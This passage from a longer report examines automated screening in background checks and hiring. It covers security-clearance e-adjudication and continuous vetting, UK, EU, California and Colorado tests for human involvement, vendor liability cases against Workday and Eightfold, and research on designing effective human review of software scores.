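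In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, took action against two affiliated firms, General Information Services and e-Backgroundchecks.com, which together produced more than 10 million reports a year. It found that they lacked adequate written procedures for people with common names or nicknames. They had to pay $10.5 million to people they had harmed, plus a $2.5 million penalty.

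The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives applicants a chance to catch these mistakes. Before an employer rejects an applicant because of an outside firm's report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute the report with the firm that wrote it, which normally has 30 days to investigate. In a pending lawsuit against the software company Eightfold, the plaintiffs argue that the act also covers Eightfold's applicant scores.

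But the act doesn't say how long the employer must wait, and employers commonly wait five business days. So an applicant can win her dispute three weeks after someone else has taken the job. California adds at least five business days if she disputes the record and is gathering evidence, but that still falls short of 30 days. The quickest remedy is for someone at the employer to look at what she sends, since a middle name or an old address may settle the matter in ten minutes.

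### Software that can only approve

A US security clearance lets its holder see classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the background investigations. According to its acting director's testimony to Congress, *An Update on DoD's Struggling Background Check System* (Overbaugh, 2026), the agency did 426,400 investigations for Secret clearances, 142,800 for the higher Top Secret level and 423,300 into suitability for other government work in the year to September 2025.

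DCSA's *e-Adjudication* describes automated decisions for Secret clearances and for the lowest-risk posts, but not for Top Secret. The best account of how this works is *eAdjudication* (Baweja, Morse and colleagues, 2020), from a Pentagon research centre. The software compares the applicant's questionnaire and the investigation's results with a list of permissible values. It approves the applicant if every value is on the list; otherwise, a human adjudicator reviews the file.

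A security clearance file goes to a person if the applicant has used drugs, has overdue debt, has a police record from the past seven years, has a relative with foreign citizenship or misremembers the month they graduated. According to ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process*, adjudicators then weigh things the software can't, such as how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time and whether they have changed. The New York and California laws require private employers to weigh similar factors, but adjudicators also consider the risk of blackmail and coercion.

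Baweja and colleagues ran the rules on 6,331 completed Secret-level files, mostly from late 2018, and compared the results with what adjudicators had decided:

| | Adjudicator approved | Adjudicator did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Software approved | 224 | 0 |
| Software sent to a person | 6,106 | 1 |

The software approved 3.5% of the files, and people approved all but one of the rest. Investigators had already marked 2,084 of the files as having no issues, but the software still sent about nine in ten of those to a person. Some flags came from mistakes in the rules. For example, boys under 18 apparently failed for not having registered for the military draft, which they weren't yet old enough to do.

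This was a convenience sample, so 3.5% isn't the rate in normal use. DVIDS's *Reforms Improve DOD's Security Clearance Process, Official Says* reports that an older version of the system decided 110,000 cases in one early year, or 24% of the Pentagon's Secret applications. At 2025 volumes, people would read about 411,000 Secret files if the system decided 3.5% of them, and about 324,000 if it decided 24%.

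Baweja and colleagues then tried looser rules. The loosest version approved 12.4% of the files and didn't approve anyone whom an adjudicator hadn't. But the sample included only one person without an adjudicator's approval, and his case was still awaiting his reply to the government's objections. A second sample, of low-risk posts, had 12 people whom adjudicators had refused or approved only with reservations. The software flagged all 12, but with so few cases, that result is compatible with it missing as many as 22% of such people. The researchers had also left out 246 low-risk cases, probably among the harder ones, that the Pentagon's adjudicators couldn't readily approve and had handed back to the hiring organisation.

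One of the most helpful changes was to let a file pass when an inquiry to a former employer came back as undeliverable. For most applicants, this probably means the firm has moved or closed. But an inquiry to an invented employer would also come back as undeliverable, and nobody would look into it.

The original design let software approve only clean files, but the government has since widened what it may approve. The Performance Accountability Council oversees federal vetting, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March describes automated approval of cases with "no or low-risk issues" and its extension to moderate-risk public trust posts. By June, 39 agencies were using the service, against a target of 68, according to the council's next report. Overbaugh also told Congress that automated rules would grant some interim Secret clearances before the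 full investigation was finished.

These are fixed rules, which officials can read and correct. DCSA is now adding AI, which one of its officials said makes "little tiny decisions" and then brings them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The AI's role is harder to assess, because an adjudicator who receives a file full of small decisions may have no reason to reopen any of them.

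### Continuous vetting

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with clearances every five or ten years. DCSA retired nearly all of these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. In their place, software continuously checks records such as arrests and sends alerts to security staff. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a job-board article citing official figures, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people covered.

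That is a low rate, but it applies to millions of people. ExecutiveGov, a trade site, reports that about 948,000 contractors are covered, which at that rate would mean some 10,700 alerts a quarter from contractors alone. Someone has to find out what each alert means. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that the backlog of alerts needing investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. Automation has made checks far more frequent and created a good deal of work for people.

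The same supplement reports that about 80% of new workers start on a preliminary determination, after checks such as fingerprints but before the full investigation ends. Only about half of agencies supplied data, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable. If the 80% figure is roughly right, continuous vetting matters more, because most new workers have already started when the slower checks come back.

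The software, though, monitors only the records of the person named on the file. It might have raised an alert if John Kurrle, the contractor who lent out his identity and clearance, had been arrested, but it could not detect that another man was using his name.

### Where approval without refusal works

Letting software approve but not refuse protects applicants from the mistake in Green's case, since no rule can turn them away by itself. In the earlier escalation formula, this removes the upper limit on *p*, so a person decides however bad the file looks. But the protection depends on the employer being willing to wait. The council says automated approval gets people to work more than 20 days sooner, so everyone else waits about three weeks longer. A government agency may hold the post for them, but a private employer might hire the next candidate.

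That delay will affect some groups more than others. The rule on relatives' citizenship flagged 1,114 of the Secret-level files, or 18%, and the most common foreign citizenship was Mexican. Adjudicators approved all but one of the files in the whole sample, so hardly any of these people can have been a real concern. Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues (2022) warn in *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* that algorithms can reflect the biases of the people who build them, and a fixed list can do so just as easily.

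The design also can't simply be copied to CV screening, where applicants compete for a limited number of interview slots. Software that "approves" 50 applicants for interview has in effect refused everyone else. Clearances aren't limited in number, so approving one applicant takes nothing from another. Letting software approve applicants but not refuse them makes sense only once they have stopped competing, which in hiring usually means after the conditional offer.

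At that stage, the software's weakness is that it can clear people it shouldn't. It looks for bad records, so a careful impostor who uses someone else's good record, as the false Kurrle did, can pass without anyone reading his case. Making the software stricter about debts or relatives would delay more honest people without stopping him.

When the insurer hires a payments clerk or systems administrator, software could reasonably approve a criminal-record check that finds nothing and pass any other result to a person, who must hear the applicant's side. A person should also confirm a new administrator's identity before he gets any passwords, even if nothing in his file was flagged.

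## What the law counts as a human decision, and who is liable

Passing a case to a person, as the insurer would with a criminal record, doesn't guarantee that the law will treat the result as a human decision. Suppose 300 people apply for the insurer's call-centre job. Software ranks them, a recruiter opens the top 50 files and invites 20 people to interview, and everyone else gets a rejection email. The recruiter clearly chose the 20, but whether anybody legally decided to refuse the 250 people whose files she never opened depends on where the insurer is hiring.

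In the UK and California, the main test is whether a person made the decision. In Colorado, it is whether the software's output affected the decision, and under the EU's AI Act, it is the software's purpose. The EU also has an older data protection rule that falls between the first two tests.

### Whether a person took the decision

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has applied since February 2026. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*, explains that involvement is meaningful only if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

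The chapter gives the example of a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and shows the hiring manager their answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice he concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though he had access to every answer and clicked to reject each person himself. The test therefore applies to each candidate separately, so when one manager fills one vacancy, some decisions can be human and others solely automated.

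In the ICO's contrasting example, software ranks candidates by their interview answers, and a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with access to their CVs, before deciding. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The reviewers in both examples had the information they needed, but only the second weighed it for every candidate. The ICO sets no minimum reading time in either example, so an employer that allows 30 seconds for each file can't be sure which example it resembles.

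An employer can lawfully either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about a candidate, or treat its decisions as automated and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. It must then tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person step in if they ask. The second arrangement is probably common already. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

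The second arrangement also takes much less staff time. At six minutes each, reading the insurer's 250 unopened files would take 25 hours. If one in ten of those rejected applicants asked for a person to look again, the reviews would take two and a half hours. The saving depends on most applicants not asking, and an applicant who doesn't know why the software ranked her 181st has little to base a request on.

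Under Article 22B, an employer generally needs the applicant's explicit consent or a specific legal ground before it can leave a decision to software if that decision uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. If an AI interview score took account of an applicant's disability, a person might therefore need to be involved in the decision. When the ICO published the report, it was still consulting on its general guidance about automated decisions and had not yet issued its guidance on recruitment.

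California's test is similar, but passing it has a different effect. Regulations under the state's consumer privacy law, which also protects job applicants, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology does this when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that wording before adopting the rules in 2025.

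If the insurer's recruiter meets all three conditions for every applicant, these rules don't apply to the ranking. If she doesn't, the insurer must tell applicants about the technology beforehand, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. It can also refuse if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

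Employers must comply with California's rules from 1 January 2027, the same day Colorado's law takes effect. In *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. Many systems may fall outside California's rules because the underlying privacy law doesn't cover the businesses that use them.

### Whether the score settled the matter

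Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. An employer can take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The UK had the same rule until it adopted Article 22A and dropped these conditions for most data, so employers can now justify automated refusals more easily in the UK than in the EU.

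The insurer would struggle to meet any of the conditions. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated sift to produce a shortlist, but a recruiter could read 300 applications in 30 hours. Consent is also a weak basis, because an applicant who wants the job has little freedom to refuse.

The employer can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter formally make the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau could avoid its duties, and the lender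 couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

A fit score could work the same way. If the insurer's recruiter refuses practically everyone who scores below 60, the score has probably determined the outcome before she opens a file. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, although the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A high rate of agreement between recruiter and score suggests strong reliance but does not prove it, because a recruiter who reads each CV first may reach the same conclusion for her own reasons.

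The case concerned credit, so applying the ruling to hiring remains an inference. SCHUFA also controlled the data in its own scoring business, while a hiring vendor often processes applicants' data on the employer's instructions, which leaves the employer responsible for the decision. Even so, the ruling makes it risky for an employer in the EU to assume that a recruiter's final click takes its process outside Article 22. The Commission proposed changes to the article in November 2025, so employers should check the current wording.

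### Whether the output had any real influence

Colorado's test is much easier to meet. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that the governor signed the current law on 14 May 2026, replacing a broader one from 2024. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law protects job applicants, among others.

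It is hard to know whether a score affected a decision, so Colorado's draft rules of 6 October added a presumption. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains that if the decision-maker sees a score, ranking or recommendation and the decision matches it, the software is presumed to have influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a promotion tool scores candidates, and the presumption holds even though the manager interviews all of them and reads their files, which would satisfy the ICO.

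Business groups objected, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute's wording. The state adopted its rules on 19 November. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), software may still have a material influence if the person responsible for the decision reviews its output, or if the employer uses it to filter or narrow what that person considers. The firm gives the example of a manager who mostly interviews the highest-ranked of several hundred applicants.

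To rebut the presumption, an employer would logically have to disprove one of the two parts of the statute's definition, by showing either that the output was a trivial factor or that it didn't affect the outcome. A dated record that the recruiter decided before she saw the score would be strong evidence. If she only said later that she had ignored the score, that would be weak evidence, because participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment who called the recommendations unimportant still followed them closely. The insurer has no rebuttal for the 250 unopened files, because the ranking is the reason nobody opened them.

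If the law applies, the employer must give notice that it uses the software and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain in plain language what part the software played. Under the August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, "internal standards or policies" would not be an adequate reason. The employer would have to disclose any score it relied on, the data behind it and any automatic ground for refusal, such as a recent felony conviction. An employer that couldn't explain how the tool had affected the decision would be breaking the law. The October draft kept most of this detail, which would make compliance difficult for an employer whose language model gives an applicant a score of 61 without a reliable reason.

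A rejected applicant can also ask for human review. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the software's purpose, its main limitations and the principal factors behind its result. This definition is stricter than the ICO's in specifying what the reviewer has to look at. But it applies only after a refusal, and only as far as review is commercially reasonable.

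The adopted rules list factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the harm to the applicant, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company refusing a review on these grounds must give specific evidence. The insurer would struggle to argue that a six-minute review is unreasonable.

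Timing is a bigger weakness. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft allowed 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 to complete the review. Employers should check both figures against the adopted text. If it keeps them, an applicant who heard from the insurer on day 30 and immediately asked for a review might wait until day 75 for the result. The draft would have suspended the refusal during the review where possible, but that helps little once someone else has started the job.

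The statute excludes some of the work that supporters of the divided approach most want to automate. Routine scheduling and the communication of decisions are exempt unless they materially influence who gets selected. A program that finds an interview time is exempt, but one that closes an application when the applicant doesn't reply within a day probably isn't. The statute also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for a person to review. This exclusion covers many AI interview summaries, even though recruiters often read only the summary.

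Technology for fraud prevention, including identity verification, is excluded too. The exclusion makes it easier for employers to check for impostors, but removes protection from honest people whom the check wrongly flags. If an employer refused everyone flagged, the 498 or so honest applicants in the earlier example might have no right under this law to an explanation or a review. However, the exclusion ends with a reference to controls "required under state or federal law", and it isn't clear whether that phrase limits the whole list or only the last item.

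Colorado can't yet enforce any of this because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. That period ends on 17 December. Under a court order, the attorney general must wait until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. If the court rejects the motion on 15 January, for example, enforcement could begin on 29 January. The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, so the earliest case in this example would be on 30 March. He has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", although Crenshaw points out that this statement doesn't bind him. Applicants can't sue under the law themselves.

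### What the software is for

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the recruiter's behaviour hardly affects whether hiring software counts as high-risk. Annex III of the act lists high-risk systems, including those intended to target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't change the classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, so an employer can't also use it to avoid that status.

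Systems that don't materially influence decisions are excepted from high-risk status. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, and checks for patterns in past decisions. A person's role can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, or that the software only improves finished work. But a provider can't avoid high-risk status just by requiring a person to be involved.

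The Commission gives examples of what the exception covers. Software that schedules interviews or turns CVs into a searchable database qualifies. So does a program that checks an applicant's professional membership against an official register, reports it as confirmed or not confirmed, and leaves any problem to a person. Software no longer performs a narrow task once it ranks applicants, or a preparatory one once it recommends what to do about a particular person.

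A tool that writes job descriptions qualifies for the exception if the recruiter supplies the duties and required skills, because writing them up is a narrow task. But if the software chooses the requirements itself, the exception doesn't apply, because those requirements help to determine who gets the job. This is one of the few places where the law covers the influence that Surati and colleagues describe, in which software shapes the criteria before anyone applies.

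A system that profiles people can't qualify for the exception. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as how well she is likely to perform at work. Sorting applicants by type of degree isn't necessarily profiling, but using the degree to predict their performance is. A CV ranking therefore can't qualify, however small a part the employer says it plays. The Commission also gives the example of a background-check tool that combines someone's records into a rating of low, medium or high risk. It classifies the tool as high-risk even though human review is formally part of the process.

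A vendor also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work. If one module extracts skills, another compares them with the job and a third ranks the candidates, the European Commission would assess the three modules together. The same applies to a group of AI agents that jointly produce a shortlist.

These guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published for consultation in May 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. National regulators will probably follow the guidelines until the Court rules.

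The AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring software start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026. An employer will then have to assign oversight to trained people with the necessary authority and tell applicants that it is using the software. The act doesn't require those people to decide each case, so an employer could in principle comply by overseeing the system as a whole and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

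Some hiring software may be exempt from the new duties for years. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. So an employer could still be using an unchanged CV ranker in 2030 without having to meet these duties. But vendors update their products often, and replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change.

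Other parts of the act already apply, including the ban on using AI to infer emotions at work. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, including an AI interviewer.

### One shortlist under four regimes

The insurer's recruiter could open only the top 50 files, or she could read all 300 properly with the scores in front of her.

| Law | She opens only the top 50 | She reads all 300 with the scores |
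|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | The 250 unread refusals are solely automated and need safeguards | A human decision about everyone |
| EU GDPR | The 250 refusals are probably solely automated and need a legal ground | Depends on how strongly she relies on the scores |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered where her decision matches the score, unless the insurer can rebut the presumption |
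| California, from January 2027 | Probably covered for the 250 | Not covered, if she understands the scores and can depart from them |

Having the recruiter read every file changes the insurer's legal position most in the UK and California. It doesn't change the system's classification under the EU AI Act, and it may make little difference in Colorado, where it would help the insurer more to hide the scores until the recruiter has written down her own view. An employer that hires in all four places therefore can't rely on a single policy of keeping "a human in the loop".

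The AI Act doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, such as a knock-out rule, and the ICO doesn't regard the result of a simple yes-or-no question as a decision. Colorado's definition is broad enough to include knock-out rules, and the state's August draft would have made employers disclose any automatic ground for refusal. An applicant whom the insurer wrongly rejects for lacking a licence might get an explanation in Colorado but not in the UK.

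### Who is liable

None of these tests lets an employer pass its responsibilities to a vendor. In Colorado, whoever makes the decision keeps the duties of a deployer even if another company runs the software, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). If a staffing firm's tool produces the shortlist, the employer that hires from it must still make sure applicants get their notices, though the two companies can agree to share the work.

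Liability for discrimination doesn't depend on these tests. Under US federal law, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group and that it can't justify, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. This applies whether a person or a program used the method. Courts have only recently begun to consider whether the company that supplied the program can be liable as well.

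Derek Mobley's case against Workday is the most important test so far. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023, claiming discrimination based on race, age and disability. He alleges that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies the discrimination claims and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

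In July 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying criteria that the employers had set. If other courts follow this reasoning, a vendor that only runs an employer's knock-out rules would be safer from liability than one that produces fit scores. The court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

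In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, so the group could be very large. The standard at that stage was lenient, and the court decided only that the applicants had enough in common to receive notice of the case. In June 2026 it allowed the class action to proceed.

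None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Mobley and the others still have to prove that it disproportionately excluded protected groups, which may be difficult if employers configured it in different ways. As the pymetrics data showed, combined results can look balanced even when the results for individual positions don't. Recruiters' actions could also matter, because the software is unlikely to have caused a refusal if the recruiter read the applicant's CV and never saw a score.

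California law may make vendors easier to sue. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for employment discrimination. State regulations that took effect in October 2025 confirm that a business can be an agent even when it carries out its functions through an automated system.

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold* are suing under consumer reporting law and don't need to show discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who had applied for jobs at companies using Eightfold's software, sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications, including social media profiles and internet activity, and scores each person from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed. They also allege that employers discard low-scoring applicants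 before any person sees them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says that it uses only data that applicants choose to share or its customers provide.

They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, like the criminal-record reports discussed earlier. A federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took a similar view of some hiring scores in 2024 but withdrew its guidance the following year. Whether the argument succeeds may depend largely on where the data came from. Eightfold looks more like an ordinary software supplier if it only analyses what the employer sends it, but more like a background-check firm if it adds information of its own.

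The act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for a wilful violation, which would total $1 million to $10 million for 10,000 applicants. Before refusing anyone because of a score, employers would also have to take the same steps as for a criminal-record report. Those steps apply when a refusal rests even partly on a report, so the insurer would have to take them even if the recruiter read all 300 files and gave the scores only a little weight.

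## Designing review that keeps someone accountable

An employer can be liable for a refusal that nobody on its staff remembers making. Few employers plan this, and it usually results from ordinary working habits.

The insurer's recruiter starts at the top of the ranked list and stops when she has enough people to interview. Her manager judges her by how quickly she fills vacancies. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it. She would have to justify interviewing the applicant ranked 181st, but nobody asks her to justify following the ranking. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suspect that people who must file a report after each override will leave some mistakes uncorrected. Nobody feels responsible for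 the 250 people whose files she never opened, and the hiring manager doesn't know they applied.

Appointing more overseers doesn't necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example that had two official overseers and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, because each overseer might rely on the other.

### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

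One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but they hadn't designed the control room. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe, and had cut corners on testing valves.

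Her cases come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, so applying the idea to hiring is an analogy. The analogy fits the recruiter who signs 500 refusals in an afternoon fairly well, because her signatures help the insurer argue that a person made each decision.

Sterz and colleagues set out four things an overseer needs to reduce risks. She must know enough about the case, the software and her options to recognise a problem, and she must have the power to change the outcome. She also needs self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a tedious job can prevent. Lastly, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent harm.

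They argue that knowledge, power and self-control are also what make someone morally responsible. If so, the recruiter isn't responsible for the 500 refusals, even if the insurer's policy names her, because she didn't know enough about them. Telling her she is responsible may not make her feel responsible either. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those with a meaningful choice.

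Conflicting duties can also undermine an overseer's intentions, even without ill will. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to guard against unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. An employer can avoid this conflict by giving the review of refusals to someone who doesn't have to fill the vacancy.

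### Better judgement or more suspicion

Even a reviewer with time, authority and good intentions must be able to recognise a mistake. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this ability using signal detection theory. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong refusals from sound ones) from her response bias (how readily she objects).

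Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. The theory usually assumes that the strength of the evidence of a mistake follows one bell curve for sound refusals and another for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A neutral reviewer objects when the evidence passes the midpoint between those averages.

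| Reviewer | Wrong refusals caught (of 50) | Sound refusals questioned (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, *d*′ = 1 | 35 | 293 |
| More suspicious, *d*′ = 1 | 42 | 475 |
| Neutral, *d*′ = 2 | 42 | 151 |

If the first reviewer becomes more suspicious, she catches seven more mistakes but also questions 182 more sound refusals. Better information or training that raises her sensitivity to 2 lets her catch the same seven and question 142 fewer sound refusals. An employer that counts only the mistakes its reviewers catch can't tell these two changes apart.

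In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants a rule for who deserved a pay rise, showed them employees' scores and a panel's decisions, and asked them to flag decisions that might be biased. Participants suspected discrimination more readily when a decision did harm or matched common expectations about who discriminates against whom. Harm had a large effect on response bias (how readily participants flagged decisions) but only a small one on sensitivity (how well they distinguished biased decisions from unbiased ones). These studies concerned pay rises, but a recruiter may likewise look harder at a refusal than at an undeserved invitation, even though every undeserved invitation takes an interview slot from someone else.

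The participants also had an advantage over most recruiters, because the researchers had told them what a fair decision was. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can detect unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical vendor that defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, and raises the question of whether the employer's overseer would have to accept that definition. The insurer should choose its own standard and write it down before anyone starts reviewing. Otherwise two careful reviewers could disagree about many files because they are using different standards.

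### Warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to add. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of warning in *Check the box!* on 93 people, 90% of them students, who played HR professionals. Each participant used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for a marketing job, and then five of ten to manage a branch of a psychosocial facility. For each job, the researchers planted three mistakes. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister".

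The experiment tested three sets of instructions with each of two versions of the dashboard. One group got only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The last group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. One version of the dashboard showed a single matching score for each applicant, and the other showed separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

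| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

By some measures, the error warning made people check more, while the responsibility notice made no clear difference. Neither led to better choices. People with basic instructions already chose, on average, more than four of the five right applicants, so there was little room for improvement, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

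The dashboard version mattered even less. People who saw a single score spent less time on the overview page (106 seconds for the first job, compared with 181), but they checked the other pages just as much and chose equally well. The abstract nevertheless recommends error warnings and less aggregated data to improve decisions. The best support for this is that people who opened more detailed pages chose better, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

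The error warning raised participants' opinion of their own decisions from 3.72 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. Two of the four questions behind those scores asked how thoroughly they had checked, so the increase partly reflects real effort. Still, an employer could end up with reviewers who are more confident but no more accurate.

Evidence from other fields is a little more encouraging. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. They also cite research suggesting that people decide better when they are held accountable for how they reached a decision than for how it turned out. The insurer should therefore ask a reviewer what she checked, and not blame her if a sensible decision turns out badly.

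### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees a score of 61 first will tend to notice whatever fits it. To counter this anchoring, the employer can have her read the application and record her own view before she sees the score. Sterz and colleagues report that having people think about a case before deciding seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, though people like the system less.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports an experiment in which 150 lay people in Spain judged mock criminal cases using software that gave wrong assessments. They were less accurate when they saw the software's assessment before making their own judgment. An experiment with bad advice can't show how much good advice people would reject if they judged first, which matters because Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode many correct recommendations. In personnel selection, Kupfer and colleagues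 cite a 2021 study in which people who saw an automated ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions than people who read the applications first, but this finding doesn't show whose decisions were more accurate.

Judging first also requires someone to read every application, which uses up the time the software was supposed to save, so it suits a shortlist of 20 better than a pile of 1,000. The software should timestamp and lock the reviewer's first answer, so that she can change her mind later without altering the original record.

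For appeals and spot checks, the employer can hide the score altogether. But if the reviewer knows that everyone in her pile was refused, she can infer the software's result. The employer should therefore mix in some applicants who advanced and shuffle the order, because a list sorted by score would show her who scored higher. With the score hidden, she may miss something the software detected, such as an expired licence. The employer can recover most of that information by showing her the software's reasons after she has recorded her view and asking her to explain any change.

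### Sampling the refusals

None of this helps an applicant whose file nobody opens, so the insurer also needs to review some refusals at random. Suppose a recruiter examines 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of such a clean sample is

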